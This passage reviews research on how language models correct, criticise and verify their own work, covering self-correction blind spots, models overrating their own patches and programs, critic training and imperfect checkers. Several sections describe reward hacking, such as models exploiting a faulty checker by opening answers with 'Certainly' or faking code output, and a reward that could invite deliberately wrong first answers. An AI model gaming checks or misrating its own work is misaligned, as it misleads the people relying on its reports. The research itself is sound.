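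To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections. This reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Over 98% of the examples were unrelated to maths, yet the model improved on maths problems, so it had apparently learned a general habit of correcting itself.

Part of the reduction in the blind spot came from the model getting worse at correcting users. On the grade-school problems, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own reply, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's message. The gain is still large enough to show that examples of self-correction can reduce the blind spot, but it doesn't show that a lack of them caused it.

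Reasoning models had a small blind spot or a negative one, meaning they did better with the error in their own reply. The clearest comparison uses the Qwen3 models, because the same model can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. Qwen3 32B reached the right answer with the error in its own reply 4.5% of the time without reasoning, 79.3% when Tsui added "Wait" and 89.4% with reasoning.

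### Changing the role inside the model

Tsui also looked for the effect of role in the activations of two small models. Tsui measured the activations at the last token of each error, both when the error was in the model's reply and when it was in the user's message, and averaged the difference. The error was the same in both cases, so the average should mainly reflect its role. Tsui then subtracted this average while the model processed an error in its own reply, which pushed the activations towards what they would have been if a user had written the error.

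On grade-school maths, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size left it at 1.9%. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 31.4%. The same direction also helped on other problem sets, except on trivial questions for Qwen, which already had little blind spot there. When the change was larger, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens the model's turn before correcting the error, as if its own text were a message to answer.

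This is good evidence that the role assigned to a text affects whether these models correct it. But it isn't the whole explanation. Even the strongest push closed less than half of Llama's gap on grade-school maths. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

### Errors the models really made

The tests with inserted errors show that models can fail to correct errors they can recognize, but not how often this happens with errors the models make themselves. To find out, Tsui took wrong answers that three small models had given and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own answers as if a user had written them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

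Qwen2.5 7B, for example, corrected between 58% and 90% of the errors inserted in a user's message, but only 6.4% of its own natural errors on one benchmark. When Tsui removed the two sources with the hardest competition problems, the second figure rose to 12.5%. If these results are typical, making such a model's errors look like someone else's would fix roughly 4 to 13 of every 100.

Tsui treats the main figures as a minimum, because a model may know enough to correct an error and still fail to do so. But the figures could also overstate how often models recognize errors, since a model that retries a problem sometimes gets it right without noticing the earlier mistake. The three models are small and old, and larger ones may differ. But for these models, the role of the text explains only a small part of why natural errors survive. Most of the errors survived even when the model had every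 reason to treat them as someone else's, as one would expect if they came from missing knowledge or false beliefs.

### Fixing an error without mentioning it

A model can also recover from an error without reporting it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning. They kept the problems where the model carried on without objecting, then asked it to audit its reasoning and name any errors. In other conditions, they also added an exact copy of the false step, labelled as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory.

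They counted a success only if the model explicitly called the step wrong. The new labels raised the success rate by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. In maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B never called the false step wrong when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so 87% of the time when a copy appeared as a memory entry.

Repeating a claim draws attention to it, which could have produced the same result. But when Chen and colleagues repeated the false step inside the model's own reasoning, the rate rose by only 7 points, compared with 47 points for the role in a matched test. Setting the step apart from the surrounding text with brackets or a tag with no role raised Qwen2.5 72B's rate from 17% to between 33% and 40%, and the memory label raised it to 70%. So more than half of the increase came from the memory label, and the rest from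 marking the step as separate.

The labels hardly changed how often the models gave the right final answer. Even without them, a model often worked out the right result and continued without mentioning the false step, much as some of Pinet and Nozari's typists corrected an error and then denied making one. Counting only the errors a model reports would therefore underestimate how many it recovers from.

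Tsui found a large difference in final answers, which seems to contradict this. A likely reason is that Chen and colleagues always asked the model to check its work, while Tsui let it continue without asking. A request to check may be enough to make a model solve the problem again, even if the model doesn't find the faulty step. The samples were small, with 30 problems in each setting, and included only problems on which the model had already failed to object. Reasoning models again had less to gain. DeepSeek-R1, tested on a handful of problems, named the error every time, no matter how it was labeled.

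### Rating a patch the model has just written

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models overrate work that they had actually written. The researchers gave models reports of faults in real software, asked for a patch (a change to the code) to fix each one, and ran the software's own tests to see whether the patch worked. The models rated each patch's correctness in a new conversation, in the same reply as the patch, or in the next reply.

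GPT-5 separated its working patches from its broken ones almost perfectly when it rated them in a new conversation, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier reply and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated it in the same reply.

The ratings rose mostly for broken patches, so GPT-5 became worse at telling good work from bad. General leniency would have raised all the ratings and left the AUROC unchanged. The broken patches contained natural errors, and GPT-5 could recognise nearly all of them in a new conversation. This result differs greatly from Tsui's for small models, though rating a patch as probably broken is also easier than producing a correct one.

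The patch's position was not enough to cause the overrating. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same settings, with each presented as Claude's own work, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. Across models, the overrating was strongest when a model rated patches it had written itself.

Telling a model who wrote a patch also made little difference. In a related test, models rated the security risk of flawed patches in a new conversation. Their average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or didn't mention an author. By contrast, Trouche and colleagues made people more critical of their own arguments through roughly the same change of stated author.

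GPT-5 judged its own patches well in a new conversation, and Sonnet judged another model's patches well in any setting. The ratings became less accurate when a model judged a patch in the same conversation where it had written it. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models recognise their own answers in this situation, but the experiment doesn't show how.

### Why reasoning helps in one test and not in the other

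Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models. Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 more or less room to reason before it rated the security risk of its patches, and found that more reasoning didn't reliably reduce overrating. The two findings are compatible because the tests measure different things.

Tsui measured whether a model that continues after an error reaches the right answer. Training on long chains of reasoning gives models many examples of stopping, going back and trying again, which is what this test rewards. Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate finished work. A model can rate work without redoing any of it, so a habit of turning back midway may not help.

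The errors in Tsui's study were also different because someone other than the model had inserted them, so they had never been through the model's own checking. A patch that a reasoning model has just finished contains only errors that its reasoning failed to catch, and more reasoning of the same kind may miss them again. A model could therefore be good at recovering from errors as it works and still overrate the result.

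### Reviewing in a new conversation

If a model judges its work better in a new conversation, the obvious remedy is to have it review the work in one. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a mix of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Song planted five errors in each piece and had the model review it in four ways, three times each.

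| Review | Planted errors found | Reported problems that were planted errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, with only the text | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

F1 combines the first two columns into one score, which is high only when a review finds many errors and raises few false alarms.

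The first version of the paper reported that a new session beat all three alternatives. While revising it, Song found that most of the recorded comments from one run of same-session reviews appeared word for word in the script that had produced the results file. Song couldn't confirm that the model had written these comments, so he excluded the run. A review in a new session still beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but no longer reliably beat a single review there (p = 0.26). Much of its average lead also came from one run, in which it scored 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the others.

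The language of the reviews may have affected even the surviving result. The texts were in Korean, and the model reviewed them in Korean in the original session but in English in the new ones. It may reason better in English, but the scoring compared its comments with Korean descriptions of the errors, which could have lowered the English reviews' scores.

This benefit is much smaller than the one GPT-5 showed when it rated its patches in a new conversation, possibly because the errors in Song's study were planted. Khullar and colleagues found the effect mainly when models judged what they had actually written, and a planted error is not the model's own, even in a text the model wrote. Planted errors may therefore understate how much a new session helps. A fair test would count how many of the model's natural errors each kind of review finds.

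Song describes one informal case with natural errors. A new session reviewed a draft of the paper and found 15 errors. A later one found 10 more, mostly in the references, including invented co-authors. The first session had checked the numbers and structure but not whether the cited authors existed. There was no same-session review for comparison, so it isn't clear how much using a new session helped.

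### Do models prefer text that is easy to predict?

People may take ease of reading as a sign that a text is correct. The nearest equivalent in a language model is low perplexity, which means that the model assigns high probabilities to the text's tokens. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity, so if models treat predictable text as good text, they might overlook errors in what they have written.

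The idea that authorship matters comes from research on models as judges of other models' answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models could recognise their own text and that better recognition went with a stronger preference for it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared how models and people chose between pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. In one case, the user had asked for a list of blue items. People preferred a plain list, but GPT-4 chose its own answer, which began by explaining that it couldn't see the objects around the user.

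Wataoka and colleagues then measured perplexity in six open models. Most favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At the same perplexity, most were about as likely to choose another model's answer as their own. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that models favour their own text only because it is familiar. However, they had no perplexity figures for GPT-4, which had shown the strongest preference for its own answers. Preferring a style is also different from missing an error, as the blue items show.

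Later results suggest that predictability has only a modest influence. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between the difference in two answers' perplexity and a judge's preference, which account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge also favoured English answers over Chinese ones of equal perplexity.

### Favouring one's own errors

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) distinguishes self-preference that hides errors from cases where the model prefers its own answer and is right. Researchers need tasks with known right answers to tell the two apart. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether programs would pass particular tests. When GPT-5's own programs had failed a test, it wrongly judged that they would pass 38% of the time,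 compared with only 1.9% for programs from unrelated models. The gap was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (30% and 17%), and there was almost none for Gemma 3 27B (52% and 51%).

Stronger models write programs with subtler faults, which could explain GPT-5's result. But even when its own program and one from any of three other capable models had failed the same test, GPT-5 was 5 to 12 times as likely to mark its own as passing. Giving GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet more room to reason didn't reduce self-preference on a separate test of following written instructions.

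Predictability doesn't seem to explain the pattern either. For the nine open models, Pombal and colleagues divided programs into four groups by perplexity. Even in the most predictable group, models were 1.48 times as likely to judge that a program had passed a test it failed when the program was their own. The groups were broad, so a model's own programs may still have been more predictable than the others in the same group. Whether a model recognised a program as its own made more difference. The ratio was 1.88 for programs it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. Recognition may not be the cause, because a model might be more likely to identify a program as its own if the program looks correct to it.

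GPT-5 may misunderstand a problem in the same way when it writes a program and when it judges one, which could explain much of its result. It was also about 12 times as likely to mark failed tests as passed for programs by GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, as for programs by unrelated models. The two OpenAI models may make similar errors.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer another explanation. A model that got a question wrong is likely to be a poor judge of answers to that question, whoever wrote them. To test this, they repeated four earlier studies of self-preference, but replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the judge chose that answer just as often, its choice did not depend on authorship.

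This accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. On one set of open-ended questions, Qwen2.5 7B had given its own inferior answers an average probability of 37.6%, of which only 4.9 percentage points remained after the correction. For Gemma 2 9B, 22.9 of 43.5 points remained, so some models do favour their own inferior answers. Most of the models in these experiments were older than GPT-5 and many were small, which may be why Pombal and colleagues found a much stronger effect in one case.

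### Whether predictability explains missed errors

Predictability is a poor explanation for the blind spot that Tsui measured. "The answer is 3" should be a very improbable reply to a question about 1 + 1 for a language model. If predictable text makes errors harder to notice, this error should be easy to notice, yet the models in Tsui's experiment failed to recover from about half of such errors in their own replies. The other inserted errors also count against this explanation, since the models had not generated those words.

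Perplexity fits the results of Khullar and colleagues better. It depends on what comes before a text, so a model's patch may be most predictable to that model where the model wrote it, and less so in a user's message. Another model's patch would be less predictable in either place. That matches the pattern in the ratings, but Khullar and colleagues didn't measure perplexity.

Natural errors also provide evidence against the idea that predictability hides errors. The probabilities Gemma gave to the tokens of its wrong answers barely predicted which ones it would later flag. If predictability hid errors, Gemma should have approved its most probable wrong answers much more often than the rest. However, those answers were only a few words long, and predictability might matter more in a long program or essay, where a checker has more text to pass over.

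## Training models to criticise and correct their own work

Tsui's fine-tuning experiment showed that training can change how often a model recovers from errors in its own replies. Whether a model also gets better at finding its errors depends on whose errors it sees in training and what the training rewards.

### Learning from written corrections

The simplest method is imitation. Researchers collect wrong answers with corrections and train a model to predict the corrections token by token. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on competition maths with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model. The model answered each problem, was told that there might be an error, and answered again. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

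| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Imitating pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same pairs, plus right answers kept right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe (described below) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

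Before training, the model changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones, perhaps partly because the message hinted at an error. Training it to imitate successful corrections made this worse, because every example began with a wrong answer. After training that also included examples beginning with a right answer, the model no longer changed any wrong answers to right ones or any right answers to wrong ones. In many of the added examples, repeating the first answer was correct, and repetition is much easier to learn than telling right answers from wrong ones. The trained models often made no edits at all.

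Imitation also teaches a model to correct errors that differ from the ones it currently makes. As training went on, one model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. Training changes a model's answers, so its errors increasingly differ from those in the examples. In programming, imitating pairs of wrong and corrected answers raised a model's success at repairing faulty programs by PaLM 2 from 47.3% to 59.8%, but reviewing its own programs lowered the trained model's accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%.

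### Rewarding the second attempt

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model therefore practises on the errors it currently makes. But when Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded correct second answers, the first and second answers both improved and the gap between them didn't grow. On the training problems, a model can earn the same reward by learning to improve its first answer on review or by learning to give its best answer first and not change it.

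Their method, SCoRe, makes the second strategy less attractive in two stages. Stage one rewards the second answer while a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the untrained model. The model can't earn more by answering better the first time, so it has to learn to revise. Stage two rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α · (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. If α is 2, the second attempt earns 3 for fixing a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for leaving a wrong one and −2 for making a right one wrong. Including the first attempt's reward, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total, while two right answers earn 2. In principle, this could encourage a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose. That doesn't seem to have happened in maths, where first answers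 improved.

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 percentage points, taking the change in accuracy between attempts from −11.2 to +4.4. The table shows that 14.4 of those points came from spoiling fewer right answers and 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones. The model didn't simply become more reluctant to change its answers, since that alone would have reduced repairs too. Repairs mattered more in programming, where they rose from 7.9% to 15.2% of problems, while spoiled answers fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

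Kumar and colleagues trained a model to answer maths problems in a single attempt, and it got 61.8% right. SCoRe's final accuracy, after two attempts, was only 2.6 points higher. Leaving out either the first stage or the bonus roughly halved the gain between attempts.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Developers of reasoning models often use a simpler reward. Software compares only the model's final answer with a key. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt receives a score called its advantage:

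advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes every token of the right attempts more likely, including any "Wait, let me check that". DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a forerunner of its R1 model learned in this way to go back and rethink, without examples to imitate. The reward also discourages changing a right answer to a wrong one, because the attempt then counts as wrong.

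This method needs an answer key, and it can reward bad reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a proof often has no final answer to check, and that a model can reach the right answer through faulty logic or lucky errors. They report that models rewarded for correct final answers often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws.

Backtracking also seems to carry over poorly to judging finished work. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model on final answers until it stopped improving, but it became only slightly better at checking its own solutions. Similarly, Khullar and colleagues found that extra reasoning didn't reliably stop a model from overrating its patches.

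### Telling that an answer is bad and saying why

An alternative is to train a critic, a model that describes what is wrong with an answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to summarise texts and criticise the summaries. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the model criticised the summary for not mentioning that the setting was a video game.

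Saunders and colleagues compared a model's ability to tell that an answer was flawed with its ability to say why. They had the model write two summaries, then chose between them in two ways. First, they used the model's rating of how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. Second, they had the model write a critique of each summary and chose the summary whose critique people judged less serious.

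The ratings picked better summaries than the critiques did, and this gap didn't shrink in larger models. The same was true for SAT, the logic problems described earlier, but for addition and reading comprehension the critiques worked better. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may contain knowledge that they don't express in their critiques. But a model can also rate an answer as probably bad without detecting any particular flaw, as Hayes and Flower's writers sometimes did with sentences. For example, the rating might be based on the style of someone who often writes poor summaries.

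Rewarding a critic only for its verdict on an answer does little to teach it to explain that verdict. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) notes that a critique with faulty reasoning and a correct verdict gets the same credit as a sound one. It proposes having the model revise its answer several times using the critique, then rewarding the critique according to how many revisions are right. *ProCrit* (2026), a paper on sarcasm detection, uses separate rewards for scoring an answer accurately and for giving feedback that improves the revision.

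Rewarding successful revisions could give a useless critique credit for a repair that would have happened anyway, since Li's models often repaired answers they hadn't flagged. Researchers could correct for this by also having the model revise without the critique and rewarding only the improvement the critique adds.

### Inserted bugs and natural bugs

To reward a critic model for finding an error, its trainers have to know where the error is. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) solved this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* by paying programmers to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The programmers described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three tries. They also ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a critic called CriticGPT.

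With unaltered code, the programmers often couldn't tell what a critique had missed, and many programs contained no serious bug. The programmers also agreed less about which critiques were better. In automatic grading by GPT-4, critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse at finding both inserted and natural bugs.

Training on inserted bugs therefore helped with natural ones, which seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' result that practice on other errors transferred poorly. But the tests differed. CriticGPT only had to criticise code, and a person had already caught the natural bugs in its test, so they were probably easier than most. McAleese and colleagues list the difference between inserted bugs and a model's own errors as a key limitation. On the natural bugs, people preferred the trained critics' reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

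CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but raised more false alarms, and McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by changing how strongly their software favoured longer critiques. Programmers working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms.

### Paying a model to report its own errors

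Shao and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for writing proofs, with the help of a verifier that scored proofs and described their faults. Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the verifier received more reward the closer its score came to theirs. But it could give a flawed proof the right score while describing faults that didn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result.

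Rewarding the verifier according to the meta-verifier's judgements of its analyses raised their average quality score from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing how accurately the verifier scored proofs. The meta-verifier also assigned those quality scores, however, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

The model that wrote the proofs, called the prover, needed training of its own. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues changed its reward to:

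reward = 0.76 · (proof score) + 0.24 · (accuracy of its self-assessment) · (quality of its analysis)

A prover that produces a fatally flawed proof earns nothing if it rates the proof as perfect, but up to 0.24 if it reports the flaw correctly. A correct proof earns 0.76 even if the prover wrongly rates it as worthless, and 1 if the prover assesses it correctly. The prover therefore earns something for finding an error it can't fix, but much more for fixing the error before it finishes.

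With extensive searching and checking, the model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the model's own verifier. On problems it couldn't fully solve, it usually identified the flaws in its proofs.

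### Learning from a model that has seen the solution

Wu and Raghunathan found a way to train a critic on natural errors without needing people to locate them. A model that can't find the flaw in its own solution can often find it when shown a correct solution. The researchers used two copies of the same model as critics. The teacher copy saw both the attempt and a correct solution. The other copy saw only the attempt and learned to give the same feedback as the teacher, with an added reward for a correct verdict. After training, the critic worked without reference solutions.

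In one test, Qwen3 8B attempted a problem, a trained critic commented, and Qwen tried again, for up to 20 rounds. On maths problems that Qwen had solved less than a fifth of the time, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained critic and 20.6% with an untrained one. On the hardest science questions, accuracy was 21.0% with the trained critic, 2.1% with the untrained one and 1.5% without a critic. The much larger Qwen3 235B, answering alone, got 8.0%.

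Rewarding the critic only for correct verdicts and adding a meta-verifier both helped much less. But Wu and Raghunathan used GPT-5.2 as the meta-verifier instead of the one DeepSeek had trained, so the meta-verifier result is only weak evidence about DeepSeek's method.

They also tested whether describing what is wrong with a solution helps more than just saying that it seems to be wrong. They used the answer key to judge every solution, so that only the content of the feedback differed. On the easier group of maths problems, the untrained critic's comments raised final accuracy by 5.2 points over a bare message that the solution seemed to be wrong, and the trained critic's comments added another 3.2 points.

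Training with the critic also improved Qwen's first answers. Wu and Raghunathan took a version that had stopped improving under ordinary training and trained it further in the loop with the critic, rewarding only correct final answers. First-attempt accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the easier group and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the harder one. The same amount of extra ordinary training had no effect.

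### The price of a false alarm

A critic trained mostly on faulty work may become too suspicious if most of the work it later checks is sound. Suppose a model gets 95% of its answers right, and a critic has the same sensitivity as in the earlier examples (d′ = 1.6). If half of the critic's training examples were wrong and the reward treated misses and false alarms equally, the critic would learn a neutral cut-off. On 1,000 new answers, it would flag about 40 of the 50 wrong ones and about 200 of the 950 right ones, so about five in six flags would be false alarms.

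The harm depends on what revision does. As before, suppose that revision fixes 35% of the wrong answers the critic flags and spoils half of the right answers it flags. The table compares two possible training rewards. One gives a point for every repair. The other uses the weights in *ReCrit* (2026): +1 for repairing a wrong answer, +0.6 for keeping a right one, −1 for spoiling a right one and −0.1 for leaving a wrong one. The last column gives the change from leaving every answer alone.

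| Critic | Repaired, of 1,000 | Spoiled, of 1,000 | Final accuracy | Reward for repairs only | *ReCrit* reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Very reluctant (h = 0.10, f = 0.002) | 1.8 | 1.0 | 95.1% | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| Reluctant (h = 0.32, f = 0.02) | 5.6 | 9.5 | 94.6% | +5.6 | −9 |
| Suspicious (h = 0.79, f = 0.21) | 13.8 | 99.8 | 86.4% | +13.8 | −144 |

Rewarding only repairs gives the worst critic the highest score. Under the *ReCrit* weights, the highest score goes to the very reluctant critic, whose cut-off for flagging answers is close to the best possible for accuracy. It flags an answer only when the evidence favours "wrong" over "right" by about 27 to 1. A factor of 19 comes from the starting accuracy, since there are 19 right answers for every wrong one. The rest comes from revision being more likely to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong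 one. Researchers who train on equal numbers of right and wrong answers would therefore have to penalise a false alarm 27 times as heavily as they reward a correct flag.

Even the best cut-off adds less than one right answer per 1,000. This may help to explain why models so readily learn to change nothing when they are trained to revise, since that is nearly the best policy for an accurate model with poor judgement. Better sensitivity helps more than a better cut-off. With a sensitivity of d′ = 3, the best cut-off would raise accuracy to 95.9%.

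Current models differ greatly in how readily they report errors. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models judge 888 university-level proofs that experts had already checked. Their main score, balanced F1, combines accuracy on valid and invalid proofs with equal weight.

| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs rejected | d′ | c | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
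| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 21% | 1.4 | 0.1 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 6% | 1.5 | 0.8 | 64.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 4% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 54.4 |

GPT-5.5 has by far the best score because its cut-off is more neutral, which suits this measure. All three models are about equally good at telling valid proofs from invalid ones. If 95% of the proofs were valid, Claude would judge 93% of the whole set correctly and GPT-5.5 only 79%. GPT-5.5 also often rejected proofs for the wrong reason. When the researchers also required a sound explanation, the share of invalid proofs it rejected fell from 73% to 55%.

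Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier, using about 2,000 expert assessments and a meta-verifier's judgement of its explanations as the reward. Most of the assessed proofs contained errors, which could have made the verifier reject too many proofs, so they added about 1,200 valid proofs made by repairing flawed ones as the experts suggested.

The finished system checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. This makes the system more likely to reject correct proofs, but it still scored 82.1 on a held-out set, well ahead of GPT-5.5. Some of this lead may come from training the verifier on proofs of the same problems it was built to grade.

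### Checks from outside the model

A model can get some of its training signal from checks that don't depend on what it believes. Running a program shows whether it produces the expected output, and a proof checker such as Lean rejects any proof in which a step doesn't follow. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) gives a model at least 0.1 points for a proof in the right format without forbidden shortcuts, and at least 1 point if Lean accepts it.

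Program tests and proof checkers catch errors only in what they check. A program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement correctly translates the question its author intended.

An outside check can also supply labels for training a critic that later works without it. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) trains a critic to judge translations of ordinary language into formal logic. An exact solver, Z3, checks whether each translation is equivalent to a correct one, and the critic learns to predict the solver's verdicts. The critic can then judge translations when no correct version is available, though without the solver's guarantee.

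Training one model to both solve problems and check solutions can produce unwanted shortcuts, even when tests provide an outside check. *$V_1$* (2026) warns of an "empty solution loop". If the model practises checking on pairs of wrong programs, it may start writing empty or trivially wrong ones, because those are easy to judge.

Researchers also have to decide whether the model checks its work in a separate prompt or later in the same conversation. *FABSVer* (2026) describes methods of both kinds. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that accurate checking is harder in the same conversation, but training that way may better prepare models that will have to check their work mid-conversation.

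### When the checker makes random errors

Outside checks aren't available for all work, so researchers often use a model as the checker. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that random errors by the checker slow learning but don't change its direction, as long as the checker accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. For example, training with a checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones would still move the model towards right answers.

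Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this by training Qwen3 8B to write short programs. They reversed the test results for all of the model's attempts at a problem on a random share of occasions. Without reversals, the trained model's average test score was 0.890. Reversing up to 20% of the results lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. These estimates are uncertain, and the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points.

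Under the advantage formula, reversing every result in a group changes the sign of each advantage. If this happens 20% of the time, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times its true value. It still points the right way, which is why these reversals do so little harm. Plesner and colleagues also chose the reversals afresh each time, so the model had no pattern to exploit. Reversing the results of individual attempts did more damage. With 10% of results reversed this way, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.900 without errors.

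Real checkers gave mixed results. Qwen's best score was 0.871 when a 30-billion-parameter model predicted the test results, but only 0.704 when a 4-billion-parameter model did. With the smaller checker, Qwen's actual performance later declined while the checker's ratings of it kept rising. Each result comes from a single run.

### When the checker makes the same error every time

A model can learn to exploit a checker's consistent errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals using a deliberately faulty checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models began their answers with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but they stopped improving too early. When the accepted word was "python", they wrote imitation code with made-up output, and their accuracy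 fell almost to zero.

The checker's initial error rate didn't predict how much it harmed training. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results. Rejecting right answers usually did less harm than accepting wrong ones. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

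A checker that shares the model's false beliefs could make the model worse, not just slow its learning. Suppose the model attempts a question eight times, giving the same wrong answer five times and the right answer three times. A checker with the same false belief accepts the five and rejects the three. Each wrong attempt then has an advantage of about +0.8 and each right one about −1.3, so training makes the right answer less likely. The checker may still be right about most other questions, so its average accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

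Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested an extreme version of this situation by training a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with its own wrong answers as the answer key. Its accuracy ended up 8 to 10 points lower than after training with correct answers, and no better than after training that rewarded only the right answer format. The model's first answers still improved, but when it could try each problem several times, it solved fewer than before training.

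Zhu and Kang describe a confirmation bias loop, in which a model trained with a wrong answer key earns rewards for errors it already tends to make. Earlier studies had found little harm from such answer keys, but in the data behind one of them, at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. The model also lost much less when fewer answers were wrong, about 1.5 points when 10% were.

But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shared errors, because a key of random numbers did even more harm and left the model worse than before training. A better test would compare a key made from the model's own errors with one made from another model's equally plausible errors.

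Averaging over several attempts may not cancel a checker's errors either. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined nearly 25,000 groups of eight answers and found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on answers in the same group. By a standard formula, eight answers then provide only as much information about the checker's errors as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, independent answers. Some of the correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between problems. The practical effect could also be small, since switching between the four rule-based checkers Xin compared reversed the sign of an advantage in fewer than 1% of groups.

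DeepSeek's method is vulnerable to errors that its models share, because models supplied all the labels for new proofs in the last two rounds of training. If repeated checks found no real fault, the software labelled the proof correct, so any error that every check missed would have earned full reward. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but a spot check could easily have missed a flaw that the models rarely produced.

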